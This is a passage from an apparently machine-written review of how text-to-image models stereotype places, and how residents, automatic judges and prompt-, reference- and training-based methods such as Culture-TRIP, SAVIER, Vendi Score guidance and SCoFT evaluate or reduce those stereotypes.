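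The evaluators found stereotypes in nearly three-quarters of the images and considered about half of those demeaning. In five of the eight groups (Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Uganda), people repeatedly objected to the clothes. Even when a garment came from the right culture, it was too heavily patterned, too theatrical or out of step with what people of that age now wear. This kind of error is hard for an outsider to catch because a quick search would confirm that the garment exists, but not that people rarely wear it on an ordinary day.

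The Ugandan group objected most strongly and called 60% of its images demeaning. Gemini showed rural scenes and poor people even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One evaluator pointed out that a house in 2025 does not have to be a grass-thatched hut, and another worried that such pictures would put off tourists.

The Swiss group found stereotypes in every image but considered none of them demeaning. They said the pictures showed an idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes, partly to attract tourists. A survey only about demeaning images would have missed these stereotypes, and one only about stereotypes would have rated Switzerland worse than Uganda.

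Even people from a country can miss a mistake in a picture of it. One of the Swiss images showed a person in Bavarian lederhosen, the same mistake that prompt revision introduced in the case study by Urman and colleagues. Two French-speaking Swiss evaluators gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the group's only German-speaking member gave it 1. The French speakers knew too little about dress on either side of the German border to see the problem.

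Other disagreements were about values. The only woman in the Nigerian group, also the only member still living in Nigeria, found a picture of a Nigerian person demeaning, while the two men did not. Kiden and colleagues measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The averages ranged from 0.53 for Pakistan to −0.06 for Nigeria. Everyone in the Pakistani group was a woman in the same age range, so the group's higher agreement may be due more to its members' similarity than to clearer pictures.

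Each country had so few judges that the percentages are only a rough guide, and some of the judges were also the study's authors. A more serious problem is that the judges saw no real photographs. People asked to look for stereotypes might find them in holiday photos of Zurich too, and mixing in real photos would have shown how often this happens.

Even so, the discussions let residents suggest where an error came from, which ratings alone could not do. Mexican evaluators recognised the colourful decorations of the 2017 Pixar film *Coco*, which belong to the Day of the Dead and not to everyday life. South Koreans recognised the conventions of television dramas. These are guesses about the training data. A viewer who knew Mexico only from *Coco* would have taken the decorations as a sign that the image was accurate.

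### Asking for one's own neighbourhood

*WeDesign* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) tested whether an image generator could help people discuss the design of public spaces. In a workshop in Montreal, fourteen residents worked in five groups, each with an AI specialist and an architect or planner. The residents wrote their own prompts, whereas in the community evaluation the researchers set them. The groups typed about 440 prompts into a platform based on Stable Diffusion XL, which returned four images for each.

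Several participants wanted realistic pictures of Montreal and asked for particular neighbourhoods, famous buildings or suburban bungalows. The images were sometimes stylised, or looked only vaguely like Montreal or a European city. Residents could see the mismatch at once, and it frustrated them. Some gave up on realism and asked for floating walkways and mushroom-shaped seats instead.

As with the temple street in the Hong Kong workshop, participants who knew what was wrong with a picture could not necessarily fix it. Language made this harder. French speakers got more generic results in French, so they discussed ideas in French and typed them in English, sometimes settling for simpler words when a local reference didn't work. Participants asked for built-in translation and for a way to correct one part of a picture without losing the rest.

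Mushkani and colleagues did not count how many images were wrong, and the workshop's purpose makes such a count difficult, because a picture of a park that doesn't exist yet can't be inaccurate the way a picture of an existing street can. When an image included a wooden bench that nobody had requested, participants liked it and added it to later prompts. The same bench would be an error in a picture of the park as it looks today.

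### What outsiders can still judge

People can spot some errors without local knowledge. The generated image of Washington contained an incorrect traffic light, and a stranger could notice nonsense lettering or a staircase that leads nowhere. Outsiders can also see when a set of pictures is repetitive, as the tourism study of London, Bali and other destinations found.

People from nearby countries may be able to recognise a wrong picture of a place they have never visited. The Kazakh evaluators found Kyrgyz, Uzbek, Mongolian, Chinese, Georgian and Russian elements in images of their country, and people from any of those places might recognise their own clothes or buildings in a picture labelled "Kazakhstan". Similarly, a Bavarian would presumably have recognised the lederhosen faster than the French-speaking Swiss did.

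Outsiders are also the best source of evidence about what a picture makes outsiders believe. In the Hong Kong workshop, it took someone unfamiliar with the fruit market, P1, to show that the picture could suggest decline. Hall and colleagues recommend collecting judgements from both outsiders and residents, because if outsiders consider an image typical and residents don't, the disagreement is a sign of a stereotype.

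### Automatic judges share some of these weaknesses

Researchers who need to rate thousands of images usually use software. Hall and colleagues tested one common method, which uses CLIP to score how well an image matches the name of a region. Generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia, which were often strongly stereotyped, could score 2 to 5 points higher than generated images of Europe or real photographs. The method therefore seems to give higher scores for the same obvious signs that outsiders look for, and Hall and colleagues advise avoiding it or using it with caution.

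CLIP did much better at the simpler task of detecting whether the requested object was in the image. Above a certain score, the object was almost always there, and this held wherever the human judges lived. CLIP can confirm that a picture contains a shopfront, but its score is weak evidence of whether shops in Jakarta look like that. Tan's test on street blocks supports this, since CLIP scores predicted success barely better than chance.

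Another automatic method treats the image most similar to the rest of a set as the best example of what the prompt means. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan, in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, compared this with human expectations, using faces rather than places. They asked 133 people to choose 20 of 50 Stable Diffusion images of "a person" and arrange them by how well they matched expectations. The image that people most often put in the top two rows ranked only 40th for similarity to the others. Of the 74 people who chose the image ranked third for similarity, 55 put it in the bottom two rows. A model's typical output can be far from what people expect, and the same could be true of its pictures of a city.

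Large language models that accept images can answer more detailed questions, but their judgements also depend on a point of view. In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 3,000 real street scenes from around the world to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model described every scene eight times, once with a neutral prompt and once from the viewpoint of each of seven world regions. The researchers measured how much each regional description differed from the neutral one, using 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

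Descriptions from the viewpoint of Europe and Northern America were closest to the neutral ones, at an average distance of 0.134, compared with 0.174 for the other regions. Latin America and Oceania were farthest away, at 0.180. Most people in Oceania live in Australia, so its result is odd if the neutral view is simply Western. The models may have associated "Oceania" with Pacific islands. When Zhao and colleagues used smaller regions and asked for numerical scores, Australia and New Zealand were among the closest to neutral.

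The scores covered six qualities, including safety, beauty and wealth. They changed most under the viewpoint of sub-Saharan Africa, and wealth scores were the most sensitive to viewpoint. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash produced GeoDiv's affluence ratings, this sensitivity is another reason for caution in comparing those ratings between countries.

Asking a model to take a local viewpoint does little to make it describe a place as a resident would. Zhao and colleagues compared models' descriptions of 1,000 British and Irish photographs with those written by contributors to Geograph, a website that aims to document every square kilometre of the two islands. Asking for a British viewpoint reduced the distance between the models' descriptions and the human ones by only 0.005 to 0.016, to about 0.52. The models were also far more positive, with average scores of 0.82 to 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1,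 compared with 0.39 for people. If a model describes almost everything favourably, it may well overlook a picture that residents find demeaning.

Zhao and colleagues took pairs of street scenes and used earlier survey data to work out which scene people of different genders, ages and countries would consider safer, livelier and so on. In 81.7% of cases, the models gave the same answer for every group compared, which removed the differences in the human data. They fully matched the human pattern in only 2.2%. However, the prompts the paper describes vary the region, not the viewer's age or gender. A model that gives each scene one score can't reproduce a disagreement between men and women, so the study's design probably explains some of this uniformity.

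Most automatic audits give each image a single score, which could not have recorded that a Nigerian woman and two Nigerian men saw the same picture differently. Automatic judges are more dependable when the question is narrow and the answer is visible, as with GeoDiv's question about whether a road is paved. Deciding whether a paved road is typical of Kampala still takes people who know the city, preferably from more than one part of it.

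## What reduces stereotyped images, and at what cost

People who can't tell whether a picture of a place is typical can still change the prompt, which is the only part of the process that every user controls. Most of the methods researchers have tested for reducing clichés start with the prompt.

### Adding detail to the prompt

A user can describe the subject more fully. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps, using 300 cultural artefacts from 64 countries, including 50 examples of architecture. The prompts began with the artefact's name alone, then added its country and the kind of thing it was. For banku, a dumpling from Ghana, the image model drew a bank when the prompt contained only the name, and a man when it also mentioned Ghana. The model drew food only once the prompt identified banku as a dumpling, and even then a Ghanaian viewer saw a generic dumpling.

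Extra detail helped with some artefacts but not others. It improved DALL·E 3's picture of a Greek amphora but not its picture of a jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot. For streets, Tan found that adding the name to the prompt brings only a small gain. A user also has to know the detail before adding it, and someone who has never been to Ghana may not know that banku is a dumpling.

A language model can supply such details. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3, when prompted for a Chundan Vallam, a racing boat from the Indian state of Kerala, produced South Asian homes, people and food. It produced more relevant images from the longer prompts that DALL·E 3's automatic revision had generated. Urman and colleagues found that revision adds clichés, but here it also described the object's appearance. The revised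 prompts added atmosphere too, including warm golden light and a mood of nostalgia.

### Asking a language model to remove stereotypes

Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, used GPT-4o to rewrite 100 short image prompts so that the results would be more diverse and less stereotyped while the prompts kept their meaning. Of the original prompts, 34 named a nationality ("a photo of a Bangladeshi person"), 33 named an occupation and 33 used an adjective such as "beautiful". They call the nationality prompts "geocultural", but these prompts describe people, not places. DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core each made four images per original prompt, then made new images from the rewritten prompts.

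To score the images, GPT-4o answered a list of yes-or-no questions about whether they reinforced a negative stereotype about gender, clothing, food and so on. The score, called the Social Stereotype Index (SSI), is the share of questions answered yes:

SSI = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*

Each *x* is 1 if GPT-4o found the stereotype and 0 if not, and *n* is the number of questions. Nationality prompts have 12 questions, so images with three of the stereotypes score 0.25.

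| Type of prompt | Original SSI | Refined SSI | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geocultural | 0.36 | 0.14 | 61% |
| Occupational | 0.35 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Adjectival | 0.37 | 0.18 | 51% |

For nationalities, the average number of stereotypes fell from about four to fewer than two. The original pictures of Bangladeshis often showed markets and villages. The refined prompt asked for a confident, smartly dressed person in an urban setting, and the new pictures showed cityscapes, social events and offices. But most Bangladeshis live in rural areas, so the new settings may be less typical than the old ones, even though they scored better.

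The index doesn't measure whether an image is accurate. A person in front of a blank wall could score 0, the best score, and so could a Bangladeshi family outside a Danish farmhouse if GPT-4o flagged nothing negative in it. A flattering cliché, such as a Parisian on a café terrace, might also go uncounted. The lists of questions for occupations and adjectives cover the background, but the 12 questions for nationalities don't cover backgrounds or buildings, so a neon street behind someone from Hong Kong would count only if GPT-4o classified it as a stereotype about lifestyle or objects.

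GPT-4o also wrote the refined prompts, so it may have removed the features it later checked for. Two of the researchers reviewed 90 sets of images and agreed with about 88% of GPT-4o's answers, which supports its reading of the images but doesn't show that the refined images are truer to life. Barve and colleagues acknowledge that refinement can remove meaningful cultural detail. In an extreme example, refining "a photo of a felon" lowered the index from 0.77 to 0.33, but the new images no longer clearly showed a felon.

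The researchers also interviewed 17 people in the United States, who described or sketched what they expected before seeing any images. One participant imagined a French person among narrow streets, balconies and perhaps a café or the Eiffel Tower. Another was unsure what Bangladeshis looked like and pictured Indian friends instead. Participants often found the stereotyped images closer to what they had expected, though some also wanted more diversity.

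Each participant then compared original and refined images for nine prompts. They preferred the refined images in 72 of the 153 comparisons (47%) and the originals in 66 (43%), and had no clear preference in 15. The large fall in the index made little difference to which images people liked. This suggests that users who get a less stereotyped picture may think it is wrong and restore the stereotyped details. The preferences don't show which pictures were more accurate.

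Telling a language model to avoid stereotypes does not always work. In *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2, a language model from 2023, to rewrite a prompt for objects in different regions so that the images would be more varied but no more stereotyped. Llama 2's suggestions included a traditional African mask on a rock overlooking a savannah in Kenya. A newer language model might follow the instruction better.

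### Looking up the subject first

Another approach is to give the language model facts about the subject. *Culture-TRIP* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks up a cultural term on Wikipedia and, if it finds too little there, on the wider web. A language model uses this information to rewrite the prompt, then scores the new prompt from 0 to 10 on each of five criteria: clarity, historical background, purpose, visual details and comparison with something familiar. If the total is 40 or less, the model suggests improvements and tries again, up to five times.

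The researchers tested the system with Stable Diffusion 2 and 25 terms from each of eight countries. Eight of the 25 were buildings, architectural styles or landmarks. The researchers recruited 66 people who were from one of these countries or had at least three years' experience of its culture. For each term, participants ranked four images made from different versions of the prompt. The average rank for cultural representation (1 is best) improved from 2.73 with the original prompt to 2.18 with the full system. In direct comparisons, the full system did better than the original prompt 61% of the time.

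Simply adding the raw text to the prompt produced images that matched the description slightly less well than those from the original prompt (an average rank of 2.66, compared with 2.53). The full system helped most with terms that were rare in the captions used to train image models. It made no clear difference for the Willis Tower in Chicago, which Stable Diffusion could already draw. It could therefore be more useful for an obscure temple than for a street in Hong Kong, where the problem is which of many familiar scenes the model draws.

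Thai, Khong and Le (2026), in *SAVIER*, tested Culture-TRIP again with newer image models and 50 prompts, each naming one Vietnamese subject. For every subject, a language model drafted a list of visible features it should have, and a person checked the list. Another AI model then judged whether each feature was present (1), partly present (0.5) or absent (0):

score = 100 × Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is the judgement and *w*ᵢ is the importance of the feature. If a feature with a weight of 2 is present, one with a weight of 1 is partly present, and another with a weight of 1 is absent, the score is 100 × 2.5/4, or 62.5.

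The rewritten prompts raised the average score from 44.8 to 59.1 for FLUX.1-dev but only from 52.9 to 55.6 for SDXL. FLUX.1-dev's images scored no higher for Vietnam on a separate five-point scale, but their score for China rose from 2.54 to 3.08, possibly because a longer description can fit a Chinese building or garment as well as a Vietnamese one. SDXL's images matched the user's original request less closely, scoring 0.79 instead of 0.86.

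### Giving the image model photographs

A photograph can show details that are hard to put into words. Thai and colleagues gave SDXL up to two photographs of each subject and gave FLUX.1-dev one. Their full system, SAVIER, also has an AI model describe the first generated image without seeing the prompt. The system then compares this description with the request and facts from Wikipedia, writes up to three corrections, and generates the image again with the photographs as references. They also tried the photographs without the corrections.

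| Version | SDXL | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| Culture-TRIP prompt | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| Culture-TRIP prompt with photographs | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| Full SAVIER system | 69.6 | 67.3 |

The photographs account for most or all of SAVIER's improvement over Culture-TRIP. The corrections made no reliable difference to these scores, although they made FLUX.1-dev's images look slightly more Vietnamese on the five-point scale. They were also slow. The full system took 94 seconds longer than generating a single image with SDXL and 119 seconds longer than with FLUX.1-dev. Using photographs added only about ten seconds per image with SDXL and seven with FLUX.1-dev, not counting the time needed to find and check the photographs.

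Some images got worse. With photographs alone, the score fell for seven of the 50 SDXL prompts and eight of the FLUX.1-dev prompts. The full system added the characteristic red brick to SDXL's picture of a Cham tower, a type of historic temple, but made FLUX.1-dev's tower less recognisable. It also removed the distinctive roof from SDXL's picture of a communal house.

No Vietnamese person rated the images, and AI judges can miss cultural errors. When Rege and colleagues tried Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, it sometimes credited images for details from the wrong country, such as Chinese features in a picture of the Korean festival Chuseok. Only ten of the 50 Vietnamese prompts were about architecture, landmarks or landscapes, and Thai and colleagues did not report separate results for them.

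Some newer systems find their own reference photographs. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) lists particular landmarks among the subjects that often need outside information, and describes an AI agent trained to run several linked searches because one is often not enough. The agent in *Qwen-Image-Agent* (2026) can run up to five text searches and five image searches. In a *GenClaw* (2026) task about a real street, the agent identifies the location shown on a map, finds street-level photographs of it and uses them as references for the new image.

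*Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) introduces a test of 500 prompts based on recent headlines, for which web searches return many photographs of similar but incorrect subjects. Its agent first identifies the subject through text searches, then checks possible photographs against several sources and crops out the relevant part. These checks can confirm that a photograph shows Hong Kong, but not whether the street in it is typical.

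*Developer Guide* (2026), a tutorial for programmers, uses the image search in Google's Nano Banana 2 to make a personalised travel brochure for Japan. However, Google still recommends Nano Banana Pro for tasks that need the greatest factual accuracy (*Nano Banana 2*). Pro can use search to retrieve data (*Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*).

No published study appears to have measured whether image search makes any model's pictures of places less stereotyped. It could make them more stereotyped. Jang and colleagues found many night scenes among Google's top results for Tokyo, so a model that copied those results might show a neon-lit street instead of an ordinary one in daylight. Users can avoid this by uploading their own reference images, and Nano Banana 2 can keep subjects consistent across up to 14 images. But users would still have to choose photographs of a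 place they don't know. Ordinary street-level pictures from several districts would probably be better than the top search results.

### Making each picture different from the last

A model given accurate references can still produce the same picture every time. Askari Hemmat and colleagues tried to prevent this with contextualised Vendi Score guidance, which changes how a model removes noise from an image. The method requires no further training, but only a model's developer or someone running an open model can use it.

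The Vendi Score estimates how many different images a set effectively contains. Software compares every pair of images and puts their similarities in a table, with 1 for each image compared with itself. It divides the table by the number of images and calculates its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that add up to 1 and show how evenly the variation is spread. The score is

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

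where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. This is the order-1 Hill number with eigenvalues in place of the shares of each landmark. For two images with a similarity of *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Two completely different images score 2 and two identical ones score 1. If the similarity is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is about 1.38.

The system keeps the images it has already made. At every fifth step of noise removal, it estimates what the new image will look like when finished and adjusts it:

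new direction = usual direction + α × (change that raises the score with earlier images) − β × (change that raises the score with real photographs)

The α term moves the new image away from earlier ones, and the β term keeps it close to a few real photographs. The numbers α and β set the strength of each effect.

This was tested on everyday objects such as cars, stoves and cooking pots, with prompts like "car in Africa". Precision and recall again compare the generated images with the GeoDE photographs. Precision measures how realistic the images are, and recall measures how much of the real variety they cover. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

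| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added guidance | 0.413 | 0.337 | 0.364 |
| Away from earlier images only | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.399 |
| Towards real photographs only | 0.431 | 0.464 | 0.446 |
| Both | 0.424 | 0.493 | 0.455 |

Moving images apart increased variety but made them less realistic, and some had strange shapes and colours. Adding the photographs restored the realism. The photographs alone produced about 90% of the total gain in F1, both here and on Dollar Street, another collection of household photographs. Most of SAVIER's benefit also came from showing the model real pictures.

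It is less clear what the model learned from the photographs. The researchers used only two per object, chosen at random from any region, and using photographs from the requested region instead changed most results by only 1–2%. The model may therefore have learned how people photograph a stove at home rather than what African stoves look like. The photographs also came from the same collection as the test photographs, so some of the improvement may reflect that collection's style.

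Another experiment in the paper suggests that place names cause part of the problem. When the researchers used guidance to weaken the effect of the region's name in the prompt, F1 rose from 0.364 to 0.420. Pictures of cars in Africa, for example, may look more like real ones when the model puts less emphasis on "Africa". This is less likely to work for pictures of a whole street, which also have to show where the street is.

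The full method increased the time per image from 2.5 to 6.7 seconds. Adjusting the image at every 25th step took 3.0 seconds, but precision fell to 0.364, below the level with no added guidance. In a small study, people in five countries compared sets of generated images with real ones. They judged the new method's sets closer to the real variety 1.44 times as often as the original model's. The researchers also noticed that cars and cooking pots looked less run-down in the generated images of Africa, but they did not measure this.

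Variety across users does little for a person who asks for only one picture. A service could compare each new image with those it had made for other users, so that one person got a neon street and another a housing estate, but neither would know about the other's picture. By presenting several different pictures together, the service would at least show the user that the city has more than one kind of street.

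Greater variety may also reduce accuracy. In Rege and colleagues' study, people from 64 countries rated images of artefacts from their own culture. For FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, more diverse images tended to get lower ratings, with correlations of −0.20 to −0.30. But the diversity measure combined images from short and detailed prompts, so it would be high if a model failed to recognise the name "banku" and drew a bank, then drew a dumpling when the prompt explained more. That kind of variety isn't useful. Among images made from the name alone, the correlations were only −0.06 to −0.16, which is weak evidence that variety itself reduces accuracy.

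Adding variety to pictures can make them wrong. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users shared historically false pictures, including Nazi-era German soldiers shown as Black and Asian people, though the users had not asked for this variety. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range would clearly be wrong. A system could make the same mistake with places, for example by putting glass towers in a picture of Hong Kong in 1900.

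### Training on pictures that residents choose

General progress in image models did little to improve their pictures of less-documented cultures, at least up to 2024. Based on public votes on pictures for all kinds of prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would be expected to beat the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 93% of the time. But when Rege and colleagues asked people how likely they were to find the pictured artefact in their country, the newer model averaged 2.99 out of 5 and the older one 2.72. For similarity to real photographs, the newer model averaged 2.40 and the older one 2.09. The researchers recruited only three people per country, so these averages are weak evidence about any one country.

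Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024), in *SCoFT*, tried to improve accuracy by training a model on pictures chosen by people who knew the culture. For each of five countries (China, South Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria), they recruited at least five people who had lived there for five or more years. Each person supplied 20 to 30 captioned pictures, either their own photographs or images from a Google search. This produced 150 to 200 pictures per country, covering traditional and modern examples of cities, architecture, nature, food and other subjects.

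The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion further on this collection. Because the collection is so small, the model could copy the pictures instead of learning from them. To prevent this, they also used simpler, automatically written captions and penalised the model when its responses to the detailed and simple captions differed too much.

They also used the original model's clichés as examples of what to avoid. For each picture in the collection, the original model drew its own version with a similar layout. The training then favoured new images that looked more like the picture from the collection than like the original model's version:

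penalty = max(distance to chosen picture − λ × distance to original model's version + *m*, 0)

λ sets how much the original model's version, the cliché, matters, and *m* is the margin by which the new image has to be closer to the chosen picture than to the cliché. If λ is 1 and *m* is 0.2, an image at a distance of 0.5 from the chosen picture and 0.4 from the cliché gets a penalty of 0.3. If training changes those distances to 0.3 and 0.6, the penalty falls to zero. Because the chosen picture and the cliché have similar layouts, the model can learn from differences in the buildings or clothes rather than the camera angle.

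In a survey, 51 people from the five countries ranked images from the original model and three retrained versions. The full method improved the average rank for cultural representation from 3.07 to 1.84, where 1 is best, and the rank for avoiding stereotypes from 2.98 to 1.91. Participants from every country except India ranked the full method first. Indian participants preferred a version trained without the clichés as negative examples.

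Much of the improvement came from training on the chosen pictures. The simplest retrained version was less offensive than the original model in 63% of comparisons. The full method was less offensive than a version without the negative examples in 62%.

The method slightly reduced general image quality. A measure of how much generated images differ from ordinary photographs of many subjects rose from 4.4 to 4.8 (lower is better). An automatic score for how well images matched their prompts fell from 0.813 to 0.799, although the human participants thought the match had improved.

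Finding enough contributors may be harder. Five people can't represent all of India or Nigeria, and a separate collection for every country would still leave out most cities. Contributors also make their own choices. Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues noticed that their retrained models tended to make scenes look more modern, which they considered an improvement. That is reasonable when the original model shows crumbling buildings for a whole country, but the change could also hide older or poorer districts.

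*Where Culture Fades* (2025) reports that its improvements to image models produced scenes more faithful to their cultural setting. Its test covers 15 combinations of language and culture, with about 7,900 images that experts reviewed to remove stereotypes and errors. In one of its measures, an AI model identifies the culture from the picture. This can favour images with obvious signs of a place, as can the CLIP scores that Hall and colleagues examined. The Social Stereotype Index could penalise some of those signs, so a method might score well on one measure and badly on the other without making the pictures any more or less accurate.

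### What helps someone who cannot judge the result

Several of these methods require knowledge that a stranger to the place doesn't have. Users need to know what is missing to add useful detail, and what is typical to choose good references. Even good references may not be enough, as P1 found with the fruit market.

Developers can avoid this problem by having people who know a place check beforehand. In SCoFT, they choose the training pictures. In SAVIER, someone checks a list of each subject's features before the system draws anything, although that person doesn't have to come from the culture. In both cases, the user doesn't have to recognise mistakes, but can't tell which places have been checked. A model retrained on pictures of Mexico would draw Paraguay in just as much detail, even if nobody from Paraguay had contributed.

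None of the studies tested whether its method gives people a better idea of a place they have never visited. People familiar with the cultures judged Culture-TRIP and SCoFT, people with real pictures for comparison judged Vendi Score guidance, and SAVIER was evaluated with software. Barve and colleagues came closest by interviewing people about nationalities unfamiliar to them, but they asked which images people preferred, not what people had learned from the images.

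Strangers may misunderstand a picture even if residents approve of it. Someone who has never been to Hong Kong might conclude from an accurate picture of a housing estate that the city is poor. A caption explaining that many residents live in such estates might help. Researchers could test this by showing people the picture with or without the caption and asking how common they think such housing is.

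Real photographs made the largest difference in both SAVIER and the tests of Vendi Score guidance, and users can look at them directly without waiting for better image models. As Tan's comparison suggested, photographs can be a better guide to a real street than a generated picture. If the scene has to be invented, as in an illustration for a story, the same photographs can serve as references.
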